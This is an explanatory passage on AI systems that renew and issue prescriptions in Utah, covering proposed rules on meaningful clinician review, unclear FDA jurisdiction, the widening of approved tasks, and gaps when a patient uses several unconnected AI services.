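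Public Citizen rejects the comparison with a licensed doctor because no software can take on a professional's ethical duties. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that draft legislation Utah published on 24 November would hold the company responsible as a provider, which addresses part of this objection. The draft distinguishes three kinds of system: those that wait for a clinician's decision, those that act first under an approved protocol, and those that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. Review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the output for the individual patient before she receives it. Doctronic's later phases, in which doctors check renewals afterwards or only in samples, would not meet that definition.

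US law also splits oversight between the states, which license clinicians, and the FDA, which regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of medical practice and wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, also raised the question of FDA permission for Nolla, since a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. IDx-DR had to pass a trial with preset thresholds before it could screen anyone, whereas much of the evidence on Utah's systems is coming from patients who are already using them.

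Permission for a single task can also expand. Michelle Mello of Stanford warned in JAMA Health Forum that companies may make significant changes after approval without facing the same scrutiny. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs to its list, and Oskowitz imagines the AI ordering tests and interpreting the results. Utah expanded its permission from renewals to new prescriptions in nine months, and its officials have asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

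Even if every system stays within its task, a patient may use several that don't share information. A woman could renew her contraceptive pill through one AI and get her acne cream through another. If she stops the pill because she wants a baby, a family doctor who prescribed both would have a reason to reconsider the cream, but the acne AI would learn of the change only if it asked her again.
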